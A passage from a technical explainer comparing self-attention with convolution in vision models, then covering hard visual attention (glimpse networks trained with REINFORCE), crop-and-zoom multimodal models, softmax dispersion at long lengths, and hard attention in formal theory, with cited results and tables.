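| The vector at the current position | 81.8% | 83.4% |

In the small model, separate fixed coefficients for each position scored a point lower than attention. Sharing one kernel across all positions recovered that point, even though the kernel did not depend on the input. Computing the kernel from the input added about another half point in the small model but almost nothing in the large one.

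The results on other tasks were mixed. At locating objects, plain depth-wise convolution scored 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than attention, while the version that computes a kernel at each position roughly matched attention. At labeling every pixel, the small convolutional models beat attention by 1.0 to 1.7 points, and the large models scored nearly the same. Comparing pairs of positions therefore had no consistent advantage inside a small window. These experiments can't show whether it helps over longer distances, because none of the local designs could compare distant positions.

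Position information clearly helped. Han and colleagues cite the Swin team's result that removing the learned coefficients for relative position lowered performance by 1.2 points. A convolution doesn't need these coefficients because its kernel already has relative position built in.

### Why enough heads can express any convolution

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer can express any convolution with a square kernel if the layer uses relative positions and has one head for each pixel the kernel covers. Nine heads are therefore enough for a 3-by-3 kernel. The size of each head must also be at least the number of output channels.

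The proof builds the layer directly, in two steps.

1. Make each head copy one neighbour. Set the query and key matrices to zero, so that the content of the image no longer affects the scores. What remains is a score that depends on the offset δ between the query pixel and the other pixel. For a head that should look at offset Δ, choose

 score = −α |δ − Δ|²

This is highest when δ = Δ. As α grows, the softmax weight on that pixel approaches one and the weights on all the others approach zero. With α = 20, an adjacent pixel gets only about two billionths of the weight.

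2. Assign one offset to each head. The K² heads then copy the K² pixels in the window. Each head multiplies its pixel's vector by its own value matrix and its own part of the output matrix, which together act as a single matrix M_h. The layer adds up the results:

 y_q = the sum of x_(q + Δ_h) M_h over all heads h

This is the formula for a convolution whose matrix at offset Δ_h is M_h. Since training can set M_h to any matrix, the layer can copy any kernel.

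A transformer can produce the score in step 1. Expanding the square gives |δ|² − 2Δ·δ + |Δ|². The last term is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. The rest, multiplied by −α, is the dot product of (|δ|², δ₁, δ₂), which describes the offset, and −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂), which the head can learn. Three numbers per offset are enough to represent position.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* that K² heads are also necessary when the inputs are single pixels with at least K² channels. The parameters of a convolution with one output channel form a table with a row for each of the K² offsets and a column for each input channel. A head has one attention weight per offset and one combined parameter per channel, and its contribution to the table is every weight multiplied by every parameter. The rows of that contribution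 are all multiples of a single row, so it has rank one, and the sum of the contributions from H heads has rank at most H. Some kernels have a table of rank K², meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so fewer than K² heads cannot produce them.

Vision transformers usually work on patches, which changes the number of heads needed. If the kernel is less than twice as wide as a patch, the convolution's output for a patch depends only on that patch and its eight neighbours. Nine heads can copy all nine patches, and the output matrix can then pick out the pixels the convolution uses. Li and colleagues show that nine heads are enough for any kernel of this size and that eight are too few for some. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 heads. But the construction requires each head to be as wide as the full vector, and ViT-Base splits its 768 entries among its heads, leaving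 64 for each. The proof therefore does not show that an unmodified ViT-Base layer can express every such convolution.

The theorem shows only that an attention layer with both content scores and position scores can behave as a convolution when it ignores content. Its construction switches off the comparison of queries and keys, which distinguishes attention from convolution, and uses softmax only to select a fixed neighbour. A convolution cannot reproduce attention that depends on content, because a fixed kernel cannot change its coefficients when the content changes.

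### Do trained vision models learn convolutions?

The theorem shows what some setting of the parameters can do, but training may never find that setting. Cordonnier and colleagues investigated this by training networks with six attention layers and nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a convolutional network | 93.8% | 11.2 million |
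| Attention by position, each head learning a centre and a width | 93.8% | 12.1 million |
| Attention by position, with freely learned position vectors | 91.8% | 12.3 million |
| Attention by position and content | 87.1% | 29.5 million |

In the version that gives each head a centre and a width, the heads began at random places and spread out during training into a grid around the query pixel. In the first two layers they stayed close to it, and in deeper layers some moved further away. This pattern resembles convolution, but the design made it likely, because each head could only learn to attend to a single round area.

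The version with free position vectors is a better test. Some of its heads, mostly in the first two layers, still learned to pick out single pixels at fixed offsets. Others learned wide patterns or links between distant pixels. When the network could also use content, some heads in the second and third layers still ignored it, while others relied on it. Training therefore produced parts of the theorem's construction that were not built in, along with other behaviour. Using content also lowered accuracy by almost five points, which Cordonnier and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training more parameters.

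The trained layers were not complete convolutions either. In a variant where heads could also attend to stretched areas, the team removed 15 of the 54 heads because they covered either a very thin strip or the whole image. This left five of the six layers with fewer than the nine heads that a general 3-by-3 convolution requires. After further training, accuracy returned to its earlier level of 93.4 per cent.

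Li and colleagues tested whether starting from a convolution helps an attention network. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, used their proof to convert its layers into attention layers that computed the same thing, and continued training. The converted network reached 78.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.1 per cent for the convolutional network alone and 69.8 per cent for the same attention network trained from random parameters. All three had 400 rounds of training in total. The attention network could express the better solution, but training from random parameters on this small dataset didn't find it.

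d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, let training decide how far to move away from convolution. Each head in their model has two sets of attention weights, one from content and one from position, and blends them:

attention weight = (1 − g) × content weight + g × position weight

The gate g is the sigmoid of a learned number. The gate starts at 0.73 and the position weights are set up as in the theorem, so the layer begins close to a convolution. Adding the two kinds of score before softmax worked less well. The position scores were so large that content had no effect on the heads' attention, which helped early in training but hurt later. The gated model was more accurate on ImageNet than DeiT, a comparable vision transformer, and needed less data to reach a given accuracy.

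Convolution's built-in preference for nearby pixels seems to help most when data is scarce. Li and colleagues cite a result in which the original vision transformer, after training on the very large image collection JFT-300M, reached 85.6 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 83.3 per cent for a large convolutional network.

### Which difference matters most?

Two papers from 2025 introduce operations that lie between convolution and attention, which makes it possible to change one feature at a time. Yu and colleagues started with a 3-by-3 depth-wise convolution and added features of attention to it. The figures are for ImageNet.

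| Design | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-wise convolution | 78.06% | |
| + kernel computed from the image | 80.94% | 2.88 |
| + output matrix | 81.65% | 0.71 |
| + value matrix | 83.17% | 1.52 |
| + competition between coefficients | 84.41% | 1.24 |

The last step subtracts part of the kernel's average from each coefficient, so raising one lowers the others. Softmax has a similar effect on attention weights. Yu and colleagues call this lateral inhibition, after an effect in the brain. They consider it one of attention's two main advantages, the other being that coefficients and values adapt to the input. They argue that reach matters much less. Widening the finished operation's kernel from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 added only 0.11 points, compared with 2.25 points for the plain depth-wise convolution.

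The first gain looks more impressive than it is because the starting point was low. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution in the same network scored 81.81 per cent, and computing the kernel from the image still left the depth-wise version below that, although the ordinary convolution used far more parameters (40 million against 22.6 million). The gains also depend on the order in which the team added the features.

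Yu and colleagues write that each location receives its own kernel, but in their formula the kernel has no index for position. The network shrinks the whole image to a small grid, computes one kernel per channel from it, and applies that kernel at every position. Replacing attention with this operation raised the accuracy of the small Swin Transformer from 81.3 to 82.2 per cent and nearly doubled its speed. This result supports adapting the kernel to the image, which Han and colleagues had also found useful in small models, but it doesn't show that different places need different coefficients or that comparing pairs of positions helps. Yu and colleagues have not tried the operation on models that predict the next token, where it would need changes because a kernel computed from the whole text would reveal later tokens.

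Kang and Rocha Neto (2025), in *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors*, focus on the choice of positions instead. Their operation finds the positions most similar to the current one, scales their vectors, and combines them with a small learned kernel. If similarity means closeness in the image, the operation is a convolution. If similarity means the scaled dot product of a query and a key, and every position counts as a neighbour, the operation can be standard self-attention. The follow-up *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) explains that this also requires fixing the learned kernel at one for every neighbour, so that only the softmax weights remain.

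Kang and Rocha Neto tried both ways of choosing neighbours in ResNet-50, another standard convolutional network. Choosing nine neighbours by similarity of content gave 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the original network's 76.7 per cent. Using each method for half of the channels gave 79.4 per cent, or 79.8 per cent with 16 neighbours. They conclude that neither method is best alone.

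The combination used 10.7 billion operations per image, though, while the original used 4.1 billion. The original's score also comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. The network that chose only by content is a fairer comparison because it needed a similar amount of computation, and the combination scored 3.2 points higher. A version that searched only 32 random positions used 5.6 billion operations and still reached 79.1 per cent.

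In ViT-Base, the same operation scored 81.6 per cent with 25 neighbours, compared with 80.9 per cent for standard attention over all positions. Most of those positions seem to add little in this task.

The image experiments support adapting the coefficients to the input, and using position, more than they support comparing every pair of positions. The two papers disagree less than they appear to about the value of reach across the image. Yu and colleagues found that a wider kernel adds little once the kernel already contains information about the whole image, and Kang and Rocha Neto's network gets information about distant parts of the image by selecting them.

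### Is attention "convolution with input-dependent weights"?

*Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) treats self-attention as a dynamic depth-wise convolution whose channels share their coefficients. This description fits because, once a head has computed its attention weights for a position, it multiplies each value vector by a single number and adds up the results. A depth-wise kernel as wide as the input, with the same numbers in every channel, would do the same.

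"Input-dependent" describes several different operations. The kernel of Yu and colleagues depends on the whole image, and that of Wu and colleagues depends on the current word. Neither compares the current word or patch with the ones it combines. Attention makes this comparison to find relevant content whose location is unknown. The term "input-dependent" leaves out this step, although it is the one that most resembles how a person looks for a red coat.

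The word "convolution" is also misleading, because it suggests that each coefficient belongs to an offset. A dynamic convolution with a window of 31 words learns to produce 31 coefficients, so it has none for a word 40 places away. An attention head can use the same matrices to compare a query with any number of keys, although it may not do so well at lengths absent from its training data. Without position information or a mask, its weights do not depend on offsets.

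Attention weights also have to be positive, while a convolution's coefficients can be negative. A transformer therefore needs at least two heads to subtract one pixel from the next, as the edge filter (−1, 1) does, with output matrices that give the heads' results opposite signs.

It is less clear whether a dynamic convolution benefits from the same restriction. When Yu and colleagues applied softmax to their kernels, training collapsed, which they attributed partly to the loss of the negative coefficients that detect edges and textures. In Wu and colleagues' translation experiments, by contrast, training failed without softmax or some substitute for it. Positive coefficients were neither necessary nor sufficient for training to succeed. Dividing each kernel by its length, which allows negative coefficients, scored 26.8 BLEU against 26.9 for softmax, whereas training still failed when they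 only took absolute values.

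## Hard visual attention, which picks one place to look

Convolution and transformer attention both add up contributions from many positions. Hard attention picks one position, or a few, and drops the rest. It can do so before or after the network has processed the image. The glimpse network of Mnih and colleagues picks before processing, which saves the computation that the skipped regions would need.

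The hard-attention captioning network of Xu and colleagues chooses where to look only after processing the entire picture. A 19-layer convolutional network first turns the picture into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14 by 14 grid. The captioning part then scores all 196 vectors and samples one. This saves only the work of adding up the vectors, which is a tiny part of the total.

Some designs fall in between. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FoveaTer. It runs a shallow convolutional network over the full image, then averages the vectors far from the chosen point in blocks that get larger with distance. This reduces computation in the later layers but not in the first ones.

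### How the glimpse network works

Mnih and colleagues write a location as two coordinates, with (0, 0) at the centre of the image and (−1, −1) at the top left corner. The first location is random. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The sensor cuts out several square patches centred on the location, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest. On images of 100 by 100 pixels, the patches are 12, 24, 48 and 96 pixels wide, and each ends up as 12 by 12. A glimpse therefore contains 576 numbers, while the image has 10,000.
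2. A small network combines the patches and the location into one vector, g_t. The location is useful because a horizontal stroke at the top of a digit suggests a 7, while one at the bottom suggests a 2.
3. The recurrent part updates its state: h_t = ReLU(A h_(t−1) + B g_t), where A and B are learned matrices.
4. The location network multiplies the state by another learned matrix to get a pair of coordinates. It draws the next location from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on them, with a fixed spread.

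After the last glimpse, a softmax classifier turns the state into a probability for each digit. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the model gets no reward after earlier glimpses.

The widest patch can cover nearly the whole image, at an eighth of the full resolution. This gives the network a blurred view of the surroundings, which can help it choose where to look next.

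### Why backpropagation stops at the choice

Backpropagation is the standard method for computing a gradient. It starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying the rates of change of each stage in the network. To reach the location network, it would have to pass through the glimpse and then its coordinates.

The chain of derivatives breaks at the glimpse's coordinates, because they come from a random draw and a tiny shift in them normally leaves the glimpse unchanged. Blurring the edges of the patches would make the glimpse change smoothly, but the gradient would still describe only the effect of a small shift. If the model is looking for a red coat at the far end of a station platform and its glimpse shows the ceiling, a small shift won't bring the coat into view.

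Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, tested two smooth substitutes in a recent glimpse network: a spatial transformer, which makes cropping differentiable, and Gumbel-Softmax, which is a smooth approximation to a random draw. Neither was notably better than placing the glimpses at random.

Only the location network has this problem. Once the glimpses have been sampled, everything from the patches to the classifier is differentiable. Mnih and colleagues trained those parts by ordinary backpropagation, using the correct label.

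### The REINFORCE gradient

The location network is trained with REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE differentiates the probability of choosing a glimpse, not the glimpse itself.

Take a single choice. Let p(l) be the probability of drawing location l, and R(l) the reward that follows. The aim is to maximise the expected reward:

J = the sum of p(l) R(l) over all locations l

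Only p depends on the parameters of the location network. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to those parameters,

∇J = the sum of R(l) ∇p(l) over all locations l

Computing this sum directly would mean trying every location. But the gradient of log p(l) is ∇p(l) / p(l), so ∇p(l) can be replaced by p(l) ∇log p(l):

∇J = the sum of p(l) R(l) ∇log p(l) over all locations l

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its location, so the sum is an average over the locations the network would draw. Running the network once and computing R(l) ∇log p(l) therefore gives an estimate of the sum that is right on average. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the method works even though the reward jumps between 0 and 1.

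The probability of a sequence of glimpses is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

estimate = R × (the sum of ∇log p(l_t) over all steps t)

If the glimpse location l is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gradient of log p(l) with respect to μ is (l − μ) / σ². A correct answer therefore moves the mean towards where the glimpse landed. All the glimpses in a sequence share the same reward, including any that landed on empty background, so the network needs many examples to learn which ones helped.

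### What a baseline does

Single-draw estimates can be very noisy. Suppose a network is equally likely to look left or right, and only looking left leads to a correct answer. Let its one parameter be the left score minus the right score. Then ∇log p is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The true gradient is 0.25, but a single draw gives either 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 or 0 × (−0.5) = 0.

A baseline is a number b that the method subtracts from the reward. If b is 0.5, the average reward, looking left gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and looking right gives (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Both draws now give the exact gradient, and a wrong answer teaches the network as much as a correct one. (The match is perfect only because the two choices are equally likely. Normally, a good baseline reduces the noise without removing it.)

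A baseline helps more when all the rewards are far from zero. If the rewards were 101 and 100, the estimates without a baseline would be 50.5 and −50. They would still average 0.25, but it would take a huge number of draws to estimate that average accurately. A baseline of 100.5 makes both estimates 0.25.

Subtracting b doesn't change the average, because the term it adds is

the sum of p(l) b ∇log p(l) = b × (the sum of ∇p(l)) = b × ∇(the sum of p(l)) = b × ∇1 = 0

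This works because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline b must not depend on the location drawn, but it can depend on what the network saw earlier. Mnih and colleagues train the network to predict the reward from its current state and use the prediction as the baseline. A correct answer on an easy image then changes the parameters very little.

### Finding a digit among clutter

The first test used centred handwritten digits in images 28 pixels square. Each glimpse was a single patch of 8 by 8 pixels, too small to show a whole digit. With one random glimpse, the network got 42.85 per cent of the digits wrong. The error fell to 6.27 per cent with two glimpses and 1.29 per cent with six, so the network can evidently combine partial views. An ordinary network that received the whole image did about as well, with an error of 1.35 per cent.

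For a harder test, the team put each digit at a random place in a larger image and scattered 8 by 8 fragments of other digits around it. The table shows the error rates for networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters.

| Network | 60 by 60 pixels, 4 fragments | 100 by 100 pixels, 8 fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 7.83% | 16.51% |
| 4 glimpses | 7.1% | 14.95% |
| 6 glimpses | 5.88% | 11.58% |
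| 8 glimpses | 5.23% | 10.83% |

On the larger images, the network that took eight glimpses made about a third fewer errors than the convolutional network. The gap was smaller on 60 by 60 images without clutter, where the glimpse network's error rate was 1.84 per cent and the convolutional network's was 2.31 per cent. This fits Mnih and colleagues' explanation that a glimpse network can ignore clutter by not looking at it. However, the convolutional network had only one convolutional layer, so the result is weak evidence of how glimpses compare with the much deeper networks that were already standard for photographs.

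Glimpses reduce the input more for larger images. Eight glimpses of a 100 by 100 image read 4,608 numbers, less than half of the 10,000 pixels. On the 60 by 60 images, where each glimpse had three patches, eight glimpses read 3,456 numbers, almost as many as the 3,600 pixels. The network's computation grows much more slowly than the number of pixels. Mnih and colleagues write that it doesn't change between the two sizes, but this is only roughly true because they added a fourth patch for the larger images.

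They also trained a version to play a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The network received a reward only for a catch, and it learned to track the ball and catch it about 85 per cent of the time. But when the team had the network choose from a fixed set of locations instead of sampling coordinates, it was difficult to train with more than 25 locations.

### One set of attention weights, used in two ways

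The captioning network of Xu and colleagues chooses one of 196 image locations for each word. Its attention weights depend on the image vectors and on a recurrent state that summarises the caption so far.

The attention weights from the earlier worked example show how the soft version's blend is related to the hard version's random draw:

| Item | Attention weight | Value | Hard attention outputs this value |
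|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | (10, 0) | 66.5% of the time |
| 2 | 0.245 | (0, 10) | 24.5% of the time |
| 3 | 0.090 | (10, 10) | 9% of the time |

Hard attention draws each value with probability equal to its attention weight, so its average output over many draws approaches the soft output, (7.55, 3.35). Soft attention is therefore the expected value of hard attention, although no single draw produces (7.55, 3.35).

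Drawing one item and blending them all would give the same result on average if the rest of the network were linear. For example, if the next layer subtracts the second entry from the first, the three values give 10, −10 and 0. Their weighted average is 4.2, and the blend also gives 7.55 − 3.35 = 4.2. But if the layer subtracts 8 from the first entry and applies ReLU, items 1 and 3 give 2 and item 2 gives 0, so the average result is 0.755 × 2 = 1.51. The blend gives ReLU(7.55 − 8) = 0, so a feature that is strong in about three draws out of four is lost.

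Xu and colleagues argue that in their network the difference should usually be small. The argument has two parts:

1. The recurrent state passes through tanh, which is close to a straight line over a short range. If the possible inputs lie close together, averaging before tanh gives nearly the same result as averaging after it.
2. The network predicts a word by applying softmax to a list of scores. Averaging the scores first gives a geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to add up to one. For example, if two equally likely locations give the right word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with one alternative word, the ordinary average is 0.70 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.75.

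*Show, Attend and Tell* cites earlier work showing that the geometric mean of the predictions approximates their ordinary mean. On this view, soft attention approximates trying every location and averaging the predictions, but with less computation. The ReLU example shows how this approximation can be inaccurate when the vectors differ a lot.

A ten-word caption has 196¹⁰ possible sequences of locations, or about 8 × 10²², which is too many to try. The hard version therefore maximises the average log probability of the correct caption over the sequences it would draw, which is never more than the log of the average probability. The gradient of this average is the sum of the ordinary gradient for the locations drawn and the REINFORCE term, which uses the log probability of the caption as the reward.

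### Captions from soft and hard attention

The table gives the results on three collections of captioned photographs. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words. METEOR also measures overlap, and it gives credit for synonyms. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Collection | BLEU-4, soft | BLEU-4, hard | METEOR, soft | METEOR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k (8,000 images) | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
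| Flickr30k (about 30,000) | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| COCO (about 83,000) | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

On COCO, the largest collection, hard attention scores 0.7 higher than soft attention on one measure and 0.86 lower on the other. Xu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Hard attention has a clearer lead on Flickr8k, the smallest collection.

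The two versions also differed in more than whether they blended locations or drew one. For half of the images, training replaced the hard version's draw with the soft average, so the "hard" network was also trained on many blends. The soft version had a gate that could scale down its whole output, and a penalty that encouraged it to give every part of the image about the same total weight over the caption. Xu and colleagues found that this penalty was important for its BLEU score. The table therefore can't show which kind of attention is better, but it is fair evidence that choosing a single location lowers performance only slightly in this task.

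### Why soft attention prevailed

Ease of training explains the later dominance of soft attention much better than caption quality does. Xu and colleagues call training the soft version "trivial", but to train the hard version reliably, they needed a baseline, a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, and the half-and-half mixture with soft attention.

Soft attention also gets more information from each example. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the blended vector. Giving item i more weight changes the loss in proportion to the dot product of G and the item's value. If raising the first entry by 1 would lower the loss by 0.1, the dot products for the three items in the table are −1, 0 and −1. One pass therefore shows that items 1 and 3 should get more weight than item 2. Drawing item 1 under hard attention shows only how well item 1 worked, not how items 2 and 3 would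 have done.

This disadvantage would be severe in a transformer. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and a standard 224 by 224 image gives it 197 vectors to update. If each head drew one item for each vector, a single image would involve about 28,000 random choices, all sharing one reward, whereas the glimpse network made at most eight.

Hard attention also wouldn't save a transformer much work, because the transformer has already computed the keys and values and must score every key before it can draw one. Blending the values takes only one more fast matrix multiplication. Selecting items becomes more attractive when inputs are very long, and some language models now keep only the highest-scoring tokens, without using REINFORCE.

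Sampling parts of an image takes less computation than processing all of it, but soft attention still displaced this approach because it had not been shown to work at scale. Wang and colleagues describe the early work as small models and tiny experiments, such as classifying handwritten digits, that remained far from the networks in practical use.

### Glimpse networks today

Hassler and colleagues compare 23 earlier glimpse models, from 2014 to 2026, and note that modern designs still have the same parts as the one by Mnih and colleagues: a sensor, a network to process the glimpse, a memory, a way to choose the next location, and an output. Most of the changes are in the sensor, the memory and the choice of location. For instance, Hassler and colleagues' own model keeps its memory as a map aligned with the image, whereas the 2014 network compressed everything into one vector. The map lets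 the same model label the whole image or every pixel in it.

They also found that models that learned to choose locations while learning the task did better than models trained on random locations, in both classification and pixel labelling. The advantage remained when the randomly trained models received the learned locations at test time. Good locations therefore provide better information about the current image and also help the rest of the network learn.

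Wang and colleagues built AdaptiveNN, which adds glimpses to standard-sized image networks. It first processes the whole scene at low resolution, then a series of small square patches at high resolution, which the team calls fixations. A large network, either convolutional or a transformer, processes each patch. After each one, a second network predicts how much the loss would fall if the system looked at more patches. If the prediction is below a threshold, AdaptiveNN stops and gives its answer. Raising the threshold reduces computation without retraining.

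Its training method derives directly from the 2014 one. The gradient again splits into an ordinary part and a REINFORCE part, and the predicted improvement also serves as the baseline. The main difference is that the reward for each fixation is the reduction in loss it brings plus a discounted share of later reductions, so a useless early fixation no longer gets the same credit as a decisive one.

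The table shows how many billions of operations per image AdaptiveNN and an ordinary network of the same type need to reach about the same accuracy.

| Task and network | Accuracy | Ordinary network | AdaptiveNN | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DeiT-S (a transformer) | 81.6% | 15.5 | 2.86 | 5.4 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79.1% | 12.1 | 3.37 | 3.6 times |
| Swedish traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 90.2% | about 76 | about 2.7 | 27.9 times |

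Hard attention saves the most computation on traffic signs, which are small objects in road scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels. ImageNet photographs mostly have the subject in the middle, so less of the image can be skipped. The ImageNet comparisons also make the savings look larger because they use the ordinary networks at their most accurate and computationally demanding settings, where extra computation tends to improve accuracy least. Operation counts also leave out the time lost because each fixation has to wait for the one before.

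In another test, the networks had to find specified digits in an image containing six to ten digits. AdaptiveNN found all the targets, and nothing else, in about 90 per cent of cases. The 2014 design and a close successor generally did so in no more than about 20 per cent, so hard attention has improved a great deal since 2014, even on the kind of problem it started with.

### Models that crop and zoom

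Multimodal models, which process both images and text, have brought hard attention into wide use in another form. A model receives the full image, works on the question in text, and can then select one region to crop. The crop enters its input as a new image, enlarged if necessary. This selection is a form of hard attention because the crop excludes everything outside the chosen region. The model still processes both the crop and the original image with soft attention.

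OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced this ability in o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate pictures while reasoning. o3 scored 95.7 per cent on V*, a test of visual search in high-resolution images. OpenAI also listed weaknesses, including unnecessary image operations and misreading crops that showed the right place. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not publish how it trained them. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open method that uses reinforcement learning. It starts with Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that could already give the coordinates of objects. During training, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the method compared the reward for each attempt with the rewards for the others. A correct answer earned a reward, plus a bonus if the model had zoomed in at least once. Wrong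 answers earned no bonus, so the model wasn't rewarded just for zooming in.

In early attempts, the model seldom zoomed and often picked poor regions. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by adding the bonus and selecting training questions that zooming could help answer. The model then zoomed often before becoming more selective. Its V* score rose from 71.2 to 90.1 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL without this training. Some of this gain may not come from zooming, because the training data included questions from the V* training set. The gain was smaller on HR-Bench 8K, another high-resolution test, where the score rose from 65.3 to 72.6 per cent.

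Google added a similar feature to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. The model writes short Python programs to crop or annotate an image, and the results go back into its input. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) reports a gain of 5 to 10 per cent on most vision benchmarks. At launch, the model zoomed without being told to, but other operations, such as rotating an image, needed an explicit request.

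None of this saves computation the way a glimpse network does, because the model processes the whole image first and each crop adds more computation. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) tries to avoid that addition. *S1-VL* (2026), a report on a scientific reasoning model, describes the method as training the benefit of inspecting regions into the model, so that it doesn't need to zoom when answering.

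A model can choose which parts of a video to look at before processing them. Gemini normally samples a video at a fixed rate, one frame per second by default. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a version, announced in September, in which the model chooses which segments to load, at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the sound or the transcript. Doshi and Lučić report up to 88 per cent fewer tokens, up to 66 per cent lower cost and up to 7 per cent higher accuracy, with the largest savings on long videos.

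## From weighting to choosing inside a transformer

Soft attention can come very close to choosing a single item without any change to its formula. Multiplying all the scores by the same number widens the gaps between them, so softmax moves more of the weight to the highest. For the three items in the worked example, which scored 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

| Scores multiplied by | Attention weights | Output |
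|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (7.55, 3.35) |
| 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | (8.83, 1.33) |
| 10 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | (10.00, 0.00) |

Researchers usually describe this sharpening with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. Multiplying the scores by ten is the same as using a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the item with the highest score, or is split equally among items tied for it, so for a fixed set of items, soft and hard attention differ only in degree.

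Most transformers don't adjust the temperature for each input. Instead, a head becomes sharper when training enlarges the parameters in its query and key matrices, which widens the gaps between scores. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues argue in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that very large parameters promote overfitting, and that training large transformers at a temperature of zero tends not to work well.

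### Longer inputs spread the weight out

An item that scores 5 above all the others gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 items but only about 0.015 among 10,000. To keep a weight of 0.60, it would have to score 9.6 above the others among 10,000 items and 14.2 above them among a million.

Veličković and colleagues proved that a transformer of the usual kind can't keep widening the lead in this way. Its vocabulary is finite, and each layer turns vectors of limited size into other vectors of limited size, so the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the length of the text. If δ is that gap and the temperature is 1, no item among n can get a weight above

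exp(δ) / n

This falls towards zero as n grows, an effect called dispersion.

How soon dispersion matters depends on the gap δ. The team measured this gap in every head of the language model Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. A head with the average gap, 5.69, could give no token more than 3 per cent of its weight in a text of 10,000 tokens. But the largest gap was 14.78, at which the formula sets no limit until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens. Some heads could therefore stay sharp at any length now in use, even though dispersion is inevitable in theory.

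The team also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. They compared ordinary softmax with an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the weights when they are too evenly spread:

| Number of items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

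The gains are statistically significant but small. One reason is that the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score in larger sets, and sharpening then makes the error worse. Adaptive temperature did better when the team also used it during training. It improved Gemma 2B on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting.

Another remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the number of items. An item whose score leads by 1.5 then gets a weight of 0.91 among 100 items and 0.99 among 10,000, so the weight no longer disperses. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which scaling of this kind helped transformers handle longer inputs. Differential attention, which subtracts one set of attention weights from another to cancel noise, seems less promising as a cure for dispersion, because *SEMA* (2025) shows that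 the resulting weights disperse too.

### Hard attention in formal theory

Theorists who study which problems transformers can solve often replace softmax with a hard rule, because softmax is difficult to analyse. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives such a rule by sending the softmax temperature to zero. Two versions are common. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one highest-scoring position, choosing the leftmost or rightmost if several tie, while average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. Neither involves the random draws or reward-based training of the glimpse networks.

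A proof about hard attention doesn't automatically apply to real transformers. Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so changing any one symbol reverses the answer. But in a soft-attention transformer with fixed parameters, smooth layers and position vectors of limited size, changing one of n symbols changes the output by an amount proportional to 1/n. The outputs for "odd" and "even" therefore get closer together as the string gets longer, until a later part of the network can't reliably distinguish them.

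Yang and colleagues prove that soft attention can overcome this limit if the temperature falls or the position vectors grow as the input gets longer. With a suitable temperature, softmax can approximate any average-hard transformer using the same parameters. The temperature must be somewhat lower than the gap between the highest score and the next, which can be very small. To imitate unique-hard attention, for example, they break ties by giving each position a slight advantage over its neighbour, on the order of 1/n for an input of length n. The temperature must then fall roughly as 1/n, much faster than under logarithmic scaling. These results concern what soft attention can express and don't show that training would find such a solution.

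### Functions that give exact zeros

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), can remove items completely without a temperature of zero. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and turns negative results into zero:

weight of item i = max(s_i − τ, 0)

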